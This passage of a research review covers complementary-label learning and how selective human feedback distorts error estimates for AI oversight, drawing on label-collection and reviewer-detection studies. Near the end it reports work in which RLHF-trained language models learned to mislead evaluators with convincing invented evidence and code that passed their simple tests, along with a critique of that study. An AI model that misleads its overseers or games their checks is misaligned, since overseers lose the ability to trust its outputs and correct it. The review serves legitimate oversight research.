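Each hit therefore represents at most 3 errors under uniform selection, and at most 11 when γ is 0.91. Lowering the hit rate also lowers an upper bound on the true error, but for the same hit rate that bound is much higher when γ is 0.91.

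Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, work out how many labels are enough. They assume that at least one of the classifiers under consideration makes no errors, and that training picks one with no hits on the training data. If γ is below 1, its error will be below ε with probability 1−δ once the number of labels exceeds

(4/θε) × [d × (ln 4d + 2 ln K + ln(1/θε)) + ln(1/δ) + 1], where θ = ln(2/(1+γ)).

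Here d is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The constant θ comes from a step in the proof that pairs each training item with a fresh test item and swaps the two at random. If a bad classifier gets one item of a pair wrong, that item is equally likely to land in the test half, where no candidate set checks it, or in the training half, where the error goes undetected with probability at most γ. The error therefore goes undetected with probability at most (1+γ)/2 per pair, and θ is the negative logarithm of that bound.

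The table applies the formula with d = 10, K = 4, ε = 10% and δ = 5%.

| Chance of revealing the least-rejected distractor | γ | Most errors per hit | θ | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary labels) | 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 5,500 |
| 33% (uniform) | 0.67 | 3 | 0.182 | 24,000 |
| 9% | 0.91 | 11 | 0.046 | 106,000 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 | 1.2 million |
| 0% | 1 | no limit | 0 | no guarantee |

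These are worst-case numbers, and real classifiers would probably need far fewer labels. The ratios are more informative. Going from uniform selection to a 9% chance multiplies the number of labels required by about 4.5. If overseers never reject some distractor, θ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, however many labels are collected.

Because γ is a maximum, a single distractor that nobody rejects on one kind of item raises it to 1. Cour and colleagues limit this effect by setting aside a small share of items and adding that share to the bound. If 5% of questions contain such a distractor, and γ is 0.67 on the rest, a classifier with a 2% hit rate has a true error of at most 3 × 2% + 5% = 11%. This bound isn't very reassuring for a strong model, since most of its remaining errors may be in that 5%.

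Learning is sometimes possible even when γ is 1. Liu and Dietterich prove that it succeeds under a more general condition, which is that η is above zero. Here η is the lowest ratio of hit rate to error rate among all the imperfect classifiers under consideration, which equals their lowest reveal ratio ρ divided by K−1. If some imperfect classifier has a ratio of zero, training that only minimises hits may select it, and no amount of data will rule it out.

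The condition therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the overseers. A very simple classifier that answers "heart attack" on the subtle cases may also have to give that answer on blatant ones, where overseers would catch the error. A large neural network is flexible enough to make only the errors that overseers miss, so the theorem guarantees less for the kind of model that developers now train.

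### Theorems about item-dependent selection

The ambiguity-degree results already cover selection that varies from item to item, which the literature calls instance-dependent, but they require the item to determine the correct option. When it doesn't, a γ below 1 isn't enough. In this section's first transition matrix, for example, γ is only 0.8, yet overseers rejected class 2 least often on items that more often belonged to class 1. When the correct option is uncertain given the item, Cour and colleagues also require the most probable class to be the one that appears most often in the candidate sets.

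Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, consider a developer who doesn't know the selection rule but can list the rules that seem possible. Given an item and its correct option, each rule implies probabilities for what the overseer will reject. Learning succeeds if, on every item, the probabilities for one correct option are always at least some minimum distance from those for another, a condition they call separation. They show that learning can become arbitrarily hard without separation, so they describe the condition as sufficient and "almost necessary".

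If the developer knows the rule and every item has a definite class, a classifier can separate the classes as long as the rows of the transition matrix differ. This helps explain why Yu and colleagues got about 98.6% accuracy on handwritten digits using forward correction with both an invertible matrix and a non-invertible one.

For selected rejections, separation follows from limiting how far each option's probability of being revealed may depart from uniform. Under any finite Γ, overseers reveal every distractor at least 1/(Γ(K−1)) of the time, so γ stays below 1. With four options and Γ = 2, γ is at most 0.83. Limiting only the ratio ρ would also work, but the limit would have to hold for every classifier that training might select. That is much harder to justify than a limit for one finished model.

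Wang, Ning and Roth also allow for overseers who sometimes reject the correct option. Training still works if, on every item, overseers reject each wrong option more often than the correct one, by some minimum margin. An overseer who rejects the correct option 4% of the time and the most plausible wrong option 9% of the time meets this condition. If she rejects that wrong option only 3% of the time, the guarantee no longer holds.

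Adding more overseers may not help. If two groups label different items and the developer knows of no relation between their habits, Wang, Ning and Roth prove that the combined labels can distinguish two options only if at least one group's labels can do so alone. A second dermatologist would therefore not help distinguish a heart attack from an aortic dissection, but a cardiologist who sometimes rejects "heart attack" would. The developer should also record who gave each label, because pooling the labels anonymously can make two options indistinguishable even when each group's labels distinguished them.

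Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, take a different route. They call candidate sets proper if the probability of a set may depend on the item but not on which of its members is correct:

Pr(S | x, y) = C(x, S) for every y in S.

This is the missing-at-random condition again, applied to one item at a time. It yields an unbiased estimate of the classifier's average loss, and the framework includes many earlier settings as special cases. When the overseer rejects only one option, the condition allows little that is new, because by Gill and Grünwald's argument she must generally choose evenly. It allows more when she may reject several. For example, a cardiologist produces proper sets if she always states whether the disease is in the heart, and so rejects either all the heart conditions or all the others.

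But proper sets can still contain too little information. If overseers always say "not a bus" on hard photographs of animals, the resulting sets are proper because they are equally likely for wolves and huskies, which also means they can't help distinguish the two. Bayes' rule then leaves the relative probabilities of wolf and husky unchanged, and a classifier that uses its own predictions as those probabilities can confirm its initial guess.

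### Methods that rely on tests

Most other guarantees depend on even-handed selection. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) assumes that every candidate set containing the right label is equally likely. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that developers can rank classifiers by how often their answers fall inside the candidate set, if every wrong option has the same chance c of staying in it. A classifier's accuracy is then (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the share of its answers that fall inside the set. With four options and c = 2/3, this becomes 3s − 2, the same estimator that Yin and colleagues use, so it has the same weakness when selection is uneven.

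Other researchers design methods for item-dependent sets. *Mixed Blessing* (2024) points out that the wrong labels in such sets closely resemble the right one, which makes them harder to rule out. Rejecting the most obvious errors leaves the same kind of set, because it removes the options that look least like the answer. *Mitigating Instance Entanglement in Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (2026) relates its training loss to an older family of losses with a consistency proof, which shows that training approaches the best classifier as data grow. But that proof needs specific assumptions about how the candidate sets arise, and the paper claims only a shared "intuition". The evidence for such methods is mainly their benchmark results.

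*Rethinking Consistent Multi-Label Classification Under Inexact Supervision* (2025) deals with items that can have several correct labels. It says that consistent methods for item-dependent selection are very challenging to design and leaves them to future work. The difficulty is estimating how selection varies between items. In 2026, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama still present the selected-completely-at-random assumption as the relaxed alternative to uniform selection and known transition matrices.

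Methods without a guarantee can still perform well, and an analysis by Cour and colleagues suggests why. If two similar items have the candidate sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the likely answer for both is 1. More generally, they show that a classifier of the type they study labels an item correctly if its loss is small on that item and on some close neighbours of the same class, and no wrong option appears in all of their candidate sets. Benchmarks with varied candidate sets offer many such neighbours. When overseers fail to reject the same plausible distractor on every similar item, it appears in all the sets and the neighbours don't help. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about how a method performs when overseers reject the obvious errors, unless the benchmark's candidate sets also retain the same distractors across similar items.

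### When concentrated selection helps

Cour and colleagues consider uniform selection the best case because it minimises the ambiguity degree. But in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) argue that a classifier can learn more from labels concentrated on a few wrong options.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that four classes are equally common and overseers always reject B when A is right, C when B is right, D when C is right, and A when D is right. Anyone who knows this rule can read "not B" as "A", so the complementary label is as informative as an ordinary one. The uncertainty about the right answer after seeing the label, H(Y | Ȳ), is 0 bits. If overseers instead chose uniformly among the wrong answers, it would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because the three remaining answers would be equally likely.

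Mai, Chiang and colleagues use this conditional entropy in a lower bound on the error of any classifier trained on the labels:

error ≥ [H(Y | Ȳ) − I(Y; X) − 1]/log₂(K−1),

where I(Y; X) is the information that an item carries about its class. Uniform selection maximises H(Y | Ȳ) and therefore gives the highest bound.

The theorem supports their case less than it seems to. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that gives a lower bound on the error using only the items and their classes. It then replaces the entropy of the classes with H(Y | Ȳ), which is smaller and so can only weaken the bound. A weaker lower bound doesn't show that the error itself falls. When the item determines its class, the bound is also negative, so it rules out no error rate. With ten balanced classes and uniform selection, for example, it is −36%.

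Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a classifier can learn, either. Suppose overseers reject D whenever A, B or C is right, and reject A when D is right. The conditional entropy is then 1.19 bits, less than under uniform selection, yet no number of these rejections can distinguish A, B and C. Uniformly selected rejections can identify the right class, given enough similar items.

Experiments provide better evidence. Mai, Chiang and colleagues sort images into groups by appearance, draw four possible labels at random for each group, and ask a vision-language model to name one that is wrong. On a ten-class set, the labels it chose carried 1.12 bits of information about the class, compared with 0.15 for uniform labels. On a hundred-class set, forward correction reached about 47% accuracy with the new labels and 6% with uniform ones.

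Both views can be right because they rest on different assumptions about what the developer knows. Cour and colleagues use a rejection only to rule out one option. Mai, Chiang and colleagues also use which wrong option the overseer chose to name, and this requires the transition matrix. They estimate this matrix from five correctly labelled images per class, and they assume that, within a class, the overseer's choice doesn't depend on the item.

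Yu and colleagues' simulations with ten classes of small photographs show how much it helps to know how the labels were selected. When only three wrong options per class ever appeared as labels, forward correction reached 85% accuracy with the true matrix of selection probabilities and almost as much with an estimated one. A method that assumed uniform selection reached 18% on such labels. When selection was uniform, forward correction with the true matrix reached 73%.

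Overseers who select errors by obviousness also concentrate their rejections, but nobody designed this pattern. Mai, Chiang and colleagues assign options at random, so plausible distractors are as likely as absurd ones to be among the four offered. Overseers who choose for themselves repeatedly pick the absurd ones, to a degree that varies by item. To estimate that pattern, the developer would need correct answers to the hard items, and usually doesn't have them.

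## Experiments in which people name a wrong label

In most of the training experiments so far, a computer drew the complementary labels according to a known rule. *CLCIFAR* (2023) introduced two sets of photographs with complementary labels chosen by people, and its expanded version, *CLImage*, added two more. The photographs come from standard collections with reliable ordinary labels, so the researchers could count how often people rejected the correct class by mistake and see which wrong classes they preferred to name.

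Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the 50,000 photographs in CLCIFAR10. For each photograph, a computer drew four class names at random from the full list, and the worker picked one that did not fit. Three workers labelled each photograph, each choosing from a new random set of four names. They earned three cents per ten photographs, so the 150,000 labels cost about $450.

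### What the workers chose

Workers rarely named the right class by mistake, partly because it usually wasn't among the options they were shown. Four random options include the right class 40% of the time when there are ten classes and 20% of the time when there are twenty. Dividing the overall error rate by the corresponding share gives the error rate for cases where a mistake was possible.

| Set | Classes | Mistaken labels | Mistakes when the right class was on the menu |
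|---|---|---|---|
| CLCIFAR10 | 10 | 3.93% | 10% |
| CLCIFAR20 | 20 | 2.80% | 14% |
| CLMicroImageNet10 | 10 | 5.19% | 13% |
| CLMicroImageNet20 | 20 | 3.21% | 16% |

Someone clicking at random would be wrong on 25% of those menus. Workers on CLCIFAR10 made about 61% fewer mistakes than that. In a comparable project, workers who named the *right* class of the same photographs made 78% fewer mistakes than chance. Naming a wrong class leads to fewer mistakes in absolute terms, but *CLImage* points out that beating chance by a wide margin may be harder.

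Labeling mistakes at this rate greatly distort an accuracy estimate. With ten classes, the estimator from the theory sections counts each hit as nine errors, so a perfect classifier checked against CLCIFAR10's labels would appear wrong 35% of the time. On CLCIFAR20, where each hit counts as 19 errors, the figure would be 53%.

The workers' valid choices were also uneven. In CLCIFAR10, which has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, they named "airplane" and "automobile" most often overall. When the photograph showed a vehicle, they named animals such as "bird" and "cat" more often. This matches Yu and colleagues' prediction that people reject the classes that look least like the picture.

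Familiarity also affected which wrong labels workers chose. In CLMicroImageNet10, they tended to name "pizza" and "torch" and avoid "cardigan" and "alp". In CLCIFAR20, they favoured short, concrete names such as "fish" and "people". The preferences were similar in all three rounds of labelling. In CLMicroImageNet10, they also hardly changed when the researchers looked only at menus without the right class, so mistakes do not explain these preferences.

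### Accuracy after training

The researchers then trained image classifiers on one complementary label per photograph. The table shows the results for forward correction, the method that relies on a transition matrix. One version assumed uniform selection, and the other used the actual matrix, calculated from the training photographs' true classes, which a developer would not normally have.

| Set | Ordinary labels | Uniform synthetic labels | Human labels, uniform matrix | Human labels, actual matrix |
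|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLCIFAR10 | 82.8% | 64.2% | 34.8% | 38.1% |
| CLCIFAR20 | 63.8% | 21.5% | 8.0% | 20.3% |
| CLMicroImageNet10 | 68.7% | 36.3% | 23.9% | 30.2% |
| CLMicroImageNet20 | 63.9% | 12.6% | 6.3% | 10.6% |

On CLCIFAR10, training with one uniform synthetic label per photograph gave about 64% accuracy, and replacing those labels with human ones cut it to about 35%. Using all three human labels per photograph raised it only to 45%, or 50% with the actual matrix.

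Better training methods can recover some of the loss. *Intra-Cluster Mixup* (Mai and Lin, 2026) encourages nearby examples to share their complementary labels and reports substantial improvements on synthetic and real-world labels.

### Noise or selection?

Human labels differ from the synthetic ones in three ways: some name the correct class by mistake, people choose some wrong classes more often than others, and the choice may depend on the photograph. *CLImage* tests which differences lower accuracy by removing them one at a time.

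To test whether people's choice of wrong label depends on the photograph, the researchers replaced the human labels with ones drawn from the class-level transition matrix. The new labels had the same rate of mistakes and the same popular classes, but within a class they no longer depended on the individual photograph. Accuracy barely changed, with differences ranging from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 1.8 across nine training methods and two sets. The original human labels did slightly better in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

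Next they deleted the mistaken labels in steps, from none to all. Accuracy rose with each step and approached the level for uniform synthetic labels. Finally, they took uniform labels and added evenly spread mistakes at the same rates. The accuracy curve for forward correction nearly matched the one for human labels. In a separate run on the ten-class photographs, with evenly spread mistakes based on the human error rate, forward correction reached 37% accuracy, only about two points above its result on the human labels.

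The researchers conclude that noise accounts for most of the lost accuracy and that the workers' preferences have a negligible effect. The evidence for this is good for forward correction on ten classes, but weaker for a general claim about selection.

People's preferences for certain wrong labels had a large effect on other training methods. Five methods designed to tolerate noisy labels scored 12 to 23 points lower on CLCIFAR10's human labels than on labels drawn uniformly at random, with synthetic mistakes added. The two sets of labels were meant to have the same rate of mistakes, so the difference must come from which labels people chose or where they made mistakes. *CLImage* leaves the explanation to future work.

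People's preferences for certain wrong labels can also help a developer who knows what those preferences are. For ten classes, Mai and colleagues report that a wrong label carries 0.15 bits of information about the true class when it is chosen uniformly at random, and 0.08 bits when a person chooses it. Uniformly random labels with 3.93% mistakes would carry only about 0.04 bits, so roughly half of the information in the human labels seems to come from people's uneven choices.

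The contrast is stronger with twenty classes. Uniform labels with CLCIFAR20's rate of mistakes would carry about 0.01 bits, while the human labels carry 0.05. This probably explains why forward correction reached 20% accuracy on that set with the actual matrix but only 8% with the uniform one. Guessing gives 5%. Noise made the labels nearly useless to a method that ignored how people chose, but a method that used the pattern did almost as well as with clean uniform labels.

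The resampling test also could detect little harm on CLCIFAR20. The mistakes were still in the data, and most methods were already close to chance accuracy, so restoring or removing a link to individual photographs could not lower their accuracy much further.

Knowing the actual matrix also has a drawback, because classifiers trained with it overfitted more, meaning that they began to memorise the quirks of the training labels. On CLCIFAR10, accuracy with the actual matrix peaked at about 39% during training and fell to 29% by the end, while accuracy with the uniform matrix fell only from 37% to 34%. A developer therefore has to know when to stop training, and *CLImage* used ordinary labels to decide. Blending the two matrices reduced the overfitting.

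### Vision-language models as annotators

If noise is the main problem, a more careful annotator should solve most of it. The 2025 collection ACLImage also uses random menus, but it asks a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to name a label that doesn't fit the image. Mai and colleagues report that 0.24% of its ten-class labels are mistaken, compared with 3.93% for the human workers. On menus that include the right class, the model made about one mistake in 170 and the workers made one in ten.

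The researchers trained classifiers on several kinds of label with forward correction, estimating the transition matrix from five correctly labelled photographs per class. They also tested their own design, which gives each group of similar photographs one fixed menu of four classes to concentrate the rejections.

| Labels | 10 classes | 20 classes | 100 classes | 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
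| Uniform, synthetic | 65.0% | 20.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Human workers, random menus | 39.3% | 19.8% | – | – |
| Vision-language model, random menus | 56.6% | 25.4% | – | – |
| Vision-language model, fixed menus | 81.2% | 50.8% | 46.7% | 32.2% |

With random menus, the model's labels were much better than the workers' on ten classes, which supports the conclusion that noise caused most of the damage there. But the model's labels fell eight points short of uniform ones, even though almost none were wrong and each carried twice as much information about the class (0.30 bits against 0.15). A plausible explanation is that the information was about easy distinctions. Labeling every animal "not a truck" helps a classifier separate animals from trucks, which it would soon have learned anyway, but does little to help it tell a cat from a dog. On twenty classes, the same labels beat uniform ones by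 five points, so selection can hurt or help even under the same protocol.

The fixed menus had a far larger effect, especially on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. *CLImage* abandoned a plan to use all hundred because existing methods could not learn them even from clean uniform labels.

This gain came mostly from the menus of wrong options, which the researchers control, and little from the annotator's own preferences. In a twenty-class test where each true class had a fixed menu of four wrong options, the vision-language model's choices led to 68.9% accuracy, and random choices from the same menus led to 69.8%.

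The jump from 6% to 47% on CIFAR-100 overstates the value of concentrated labels. Forward correction uses the five correctly labelled photographs per class only to estimate the matrix, which helps little when selection is uniform. Mai and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison by training a classifier directly on those photographs as well as on uniform complementary labels. It reached 44.5%. Their method's 46.7% seems to come from a larger network. With the smaller one it scored 44.8%, nearly the same as the classifier. On the 200-class set, the same adjustment leaves their method about four points ahead.

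Concentrated labels are also risky for a developer who uses the wrong training method. Accuracy for the method based on the selected-completely-at-random assumption fell from 17.5% on uniform labels to 5.0% on concentrated ones, the same as guessing among twenty classes. *libcll* lists inconsistent results, caused by varied assumptions about how labels arise, as one of the field's two main challenges, and this drop is an extreme case.

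The wording of the question can also change which wrong label a model chooses. Mai and colleagues usually asked the vision-language model to name the label that didn't belong. When they asked for the label's number on the list instead, the CIFAR-100 labels carried about half as much information, and the trained classifier scored about eight points lower. The rate of labeling mistakes stayed below 0.03% with both wordings.

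### Choosing a model from complementary labels alone

The *CLImage* accuracies given so far depend on some ordinary labels, which the researchers used to choose each classifier's learning rate, a setting that controls how fast it learns. A developer with only complementary labels would need another way to choose, and *CLImage* tests two. One uses the accuracy estimator from the theory sections, in a form that allows for any invertible transition matrix. The other scores how well a classifier predicts which labels people rejected.

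Neither estimator was clearly better. On the human labels, choosing settings with the better of the two gave a final accuracy up to about five points lower than choosing with ordinary labels. But a developer wouldn't know which one was better. In the worst reported case, the accuracy estimator picked a setting that gave 12.6% accuracy, when ordinary labels would have found one that gave 23.2%.

Selection is probably not the main cause, because the loss was even larger, up to 12 points, on some uniform synthetic labels. Sampling error explains part of the loss. The ten-class CIFAR experiments set aside 5,000 photographs for choosing settings. If a classifier is wrong on 36% of them, uniform labels name its answer only about 200 times, and the estimated error rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. The CLMicroImageNet10 experiments set aside just 500 photographs. For a classifier that is wrong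 on 64% of them, the standard error is about 10 points, compared with 2 points for ordinary labels. Sampling error that large can easily hide differences between settings.

### From photographs to AI oversight

The workers differed from someone reviewing a chatbot's answers mainly in that they could usually recognise what was in the picture. When they named "airplane" as a wrong label for a cat, they were probably picking the most convenient of several labels they knew were wrong. The dermatologist, by contrast, rejects ringworm because it is the only diagnosis she can rule out. *CLImage* therefore measures selection by convenience and contains little evidence on selection by ignorance, which is likely to be stronger on hard questions.

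The workers also had to name something for every photograph. A chatbot user can say nothing, and usually does.

The random menus stopped workers from naming the same wrong class every time, but they did not guarantee that every error had a chance of being revealed. Suppose a worker ranks the nine wrong classes from most to least obvious and always names the most obvious one on her menu. With free choice, she would name the top-ranked class every time. With random menus, she names it on only the 40% of photographs where it appears, the second class on 27% and the third on 17%. She never names the two most plausible wrong classes, because every menu offers at least three wrong options and one of them is always more obvious. A classifier that made only those two errors would look perfect, just as it would with free choice. The real workers were less consistent than the worker in this example.

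The ablations measure how well a classifier learns from the labels, whereas an evaluator wants to know how often some other model is wrong. An estimate of that error rate is biased when the labels people reject are correlated with the model's errors, and a fairly mild preference for some labels is enough to bias it. Suppose that, for photographs of cats, workers are twice as likely to name each of the four vehicles as each of the five other animals. If a classifier is wrong on 20% of these photographs, and 90% of its errors are other animals, the reveal ratio is 0.76 and the estimated error rate is 15%.

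With CLCIFAR10's rate of mistaken labels, the same classifier would appear to be wrong 43% of the time. Noise would also dominate this estimate, but in the opposite direction. An analyst who removed every mistaken label through a careful audit would lower the figure from 43% to 15%, and might reasonably believe she had fixed the problem.

These numbers are hypothetical, but the real ones would be easy to measure. The CLImage labels are public and every photograph has a known class, so anyone could train a few classifiers, list their errors and count how often the workers named them. Neither *CLImage* nor Mai and colleagues report this ratio, which would show whether selection hides more of a strong classifier's errors than of a weak one's, at least for photographs.

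Later studies do not seem to have let people choose freely among all the wrong options or had them reject answers to written questions. The *CLImage* researchers considered offering more than four options but judged that this would demand too much effort from workers. In 2026, Mai and colleagues still used CLImage as their human-labelled comparison and listed collecting human labels with their own fixed menus as a next step.

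## Experiments on which AI errors human reviewers catch

Selected feedback makes a model look better than it is if people mostly reject obvious errors and the model mostly makes plausible ones. In most experiments on this, reviewers see one output at a time and judge whether it is right. The reveal ratio ρ is then the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject.

### Planted errors of different sizes

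Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) provide some of the best graded data in *EduPanel*. They built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from Taiwanese universities, first scored 12 videos without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with each one. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, 26 of which were usable, and told the participants only that the AI could be wrong.

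The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught larger errors more often, as the second column shows.

| Size of the planted error | Share caught (ρ when reviewers see one output) | ρ when reviewers must reject one of three wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.70 |
| 3 points | 41% | 0.98 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.32 |

The last column converts the rates in the second column to ρ, which requires further assumptions. It assumes that a question has three wrong options, each as blatant as one of the three sizes of planted error, and that overseers must reject exactly one, with probabilities proportional to those rates. They reject the subtlest option with probability 29/(29 + 41 + 55), or 23.2%, so a model that makes only that error has a ρ of 3 × 0.232 = 0.70.

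If one model made only four-point errors and another made 1.9 times as many errors, all of them two-point, the experts would catch the same number from each when reviewing one output at a time.

False alarms raise the apparent error rate. If e is the true error rate, these experts would reject 0.44e + 0.10(1 − e) of all scores. They would reject 13.4% of the scores from a judge that is wrong 10% of the time, which overstates its error rate, but only 20.2% from a judge that is wrong 30% of the time, which understates it. Missed errors and false alarms cancel out at a true error rate of about 15%.

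The individual rates are rough because they rest on only 26 planted errors across three sizes. They may also be too high for hard material, because the researchers excluded errors that took outside knowledge to spot. One biology video already contained an error of that kind, placing DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

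Untrained people show the same pattern. For *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues had ChatGPT write three answers to each of 54 general questions: a correct one, a subtly false one and a blatantly false one. In one case, the correct answer said "white", the subtle version "pale violet hue" and the blatant version "a brilliant shade of neon green". Each of 419 American adults saw 18 answers, six of each kind. They rated the blatant falsehoods least accurate and clicked "dislike" on them most often. The subtle falsehoods fell between the blatant ones and the correct answers on both measures.

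The dislike clicks are especially relevant because clicking was optional, as it is for chatbot users. Participants also clicked before the survey asked about accuracy, so that question had not yet prompted them to look for mistakes.

### Plausible errors that nobody planted

*Plausibility as Failure*, from December 2025, examined mistakes that chatbots made without being told to make them. Three evaluators, all researchers in communication technology, judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds, and two analysts then reviewed their judgments. In the last round, the prompts asked about things that didn't exist, and the evaluators had to report errors. One prompt concerned a fictitious UNESCO charter on AI education. A chatbot correctly replied that the charter didn't exist but listed changes anyway, and the paper reports that no evaluator objected.

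In an earlier round, a chatbot recommended three cherry-blossom festivals for a trip to Japan in mid-May, when the trees have usually finished flowering. The evaluators rarely reported this kind of misplaced information, and they tended to score longer answers higher. The study had few evaluators and no detection rates, so it can't be used to estimate a reveal ratio. It is mainly useful as an example of plausible errors getting past educated people who knew the experiment's purpose.

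Users report the same pattern. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) concludes that students recognise obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones that take expertise to detect, such as flawed reasoning. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had encountered false output said they recognised it mainly by its poor quality. But these accounts are a selected sample, because people can only describe the errors they noticed. One respondent who hadn't noticed any errors said, "I can't rule out being affected".

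### Noticing an error and reporting it

An error enters the record only if a reviewer both notices it and reports it. When reviewers see one output at a time,

ρ = Pr(notices the error) × Pr(reports it, having noticed).

If users notice half of a chatbot's errors and report a fifth of those, the share of all errors reported (ρ) is 0.1. Paying users to report errors or simplifying the reporting form can raise only the share of noticed errors that they report.

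In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online each compare 20 pairs of AI responses, pick the better response in each pair and explain some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the page that asked for an explanation showed the response the participant had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice such a swap. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

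Some people had noticed more than they reported. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine participants described the swap although they had not objected to any of the four swaps they were shown. The questionnaire may have led some of them to work it out in hindsight. Another 11 had objected at least once, so almost half of the 20 people who showed some awareness had said nothing at the time. In other cases, people raised no objection but gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen.

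The 9% is better read as evidence of how rarely people object when the form doesn't ask for objections. It is not a reveal ratio for AI errors, because the participants were looking at a falsified record of a choice they had made, and nobody had asked them to check it.

Swapped preferences can do a lot of damage in training. Wu reversed 30% of the labels used to train reward models, which learn to score outputs from human preferences. The models kept most of their signal when the reversed labels came from the clearest comparisons, but lost nearly all of it when they came from the closest ones. Wu argues that people are also most likely to miss a swap in close comparisons. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from language models acting as judges, not from the 50 participants.

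The number of errors a company sees also depends on what it records. In the teaching-video study, experts could revise their own scores after seeing the AI's. Dong and colleagues report that they did so in 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error, and in 17% when it was right. An expert whose own score was already good had no reason to change it, so those who made no revision weren't necessarily withholding an objection. But a developer who logged only the revisions could hardly have told which AI scores were wrong, even though the experts' agreement ratings identified many of them.

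*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of clinical AI systems, and its results suggest that some automated judges also recognised an error without treating it as a reason to flag the case. Nobody knows whether the evaluators who accepted the answer about the UNESCO charter missed the speculation or saw it and considered it helpful.

### Training on approval changes which errors remain

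The evidence that models make plausible errors is stronger for multiple-choice questions than for free text. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* found that models tend to choose the same wrong multiple-choice answers as students. For free text, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) compared false answers to the same 212 questions from people and from a language model. The model's answers were closer in meaning to well-supported ones (similarity scores of 0.86 to 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.92), although an automatic detector caught the two kinds about equally often. But the researchers had asked the model for plausible falsehoods, so the result is little evidence of how plausible its ordinary mistakes are.

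Training may make ordinary mistakes more plausible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train a language model to score well on it. The language model can raise its score by being right more often or by making its errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot.

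In one task, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on their own test cases. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more for correct verdicts.

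The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column is 1 minus the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Approximate ρ, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 0.59 → 0.35 |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 0.53 → 0.30 |
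| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0.70 → 0.52 |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. After the model was trained, evaluators caught fewer than half of its errors on the passage questions, which is worse than if they had tossed a coin between the two answers. They weren't putting in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the passage questions with both the original and the trained model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

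Training changed the model's errors. Before training, the model might start out defending one answer and end up defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas the trained model's wrong programs could pass all the evaluator's tests. In one example, only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests, although it passed just 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%.

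In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Training therefore removed the errors that people usually check for and left the others. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often.

The reveal ratio therefore depends on training as well as on the overseers. Suppose half of a model's programs are wrong both before and after training, and reviewers reject no correct ones. At the ratios in the table, reviewers would reject 35% of the programs before training and 26% afterwards, although the error rate had not changed. If a developer tried to correct the 26% by dividing it by 0.70, the ratio measured on the original model, she would estimate an error rate of 37% instead of 50%.

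How often ordinary training has this effect is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the original paper's experiments and found serious problems. For the passage questions, the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models were not given the stories. As a result, the language model could seldom learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

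Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the passage questions with the general reward model, this time using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but that pattern didn't return. The shortened stories therefore explain why the model failed to learn the task, but can't fully explain the misleading behaviour.

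Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming models. The measured fall in detection still stands for the models that the evaluators saw, but it no longer shows that a well-built training process would produce such models. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. The effect is probably strongest where a model can't easily learn the right answer and the people or reward models judging it can't check its answers.

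### Experts and tools that catch more

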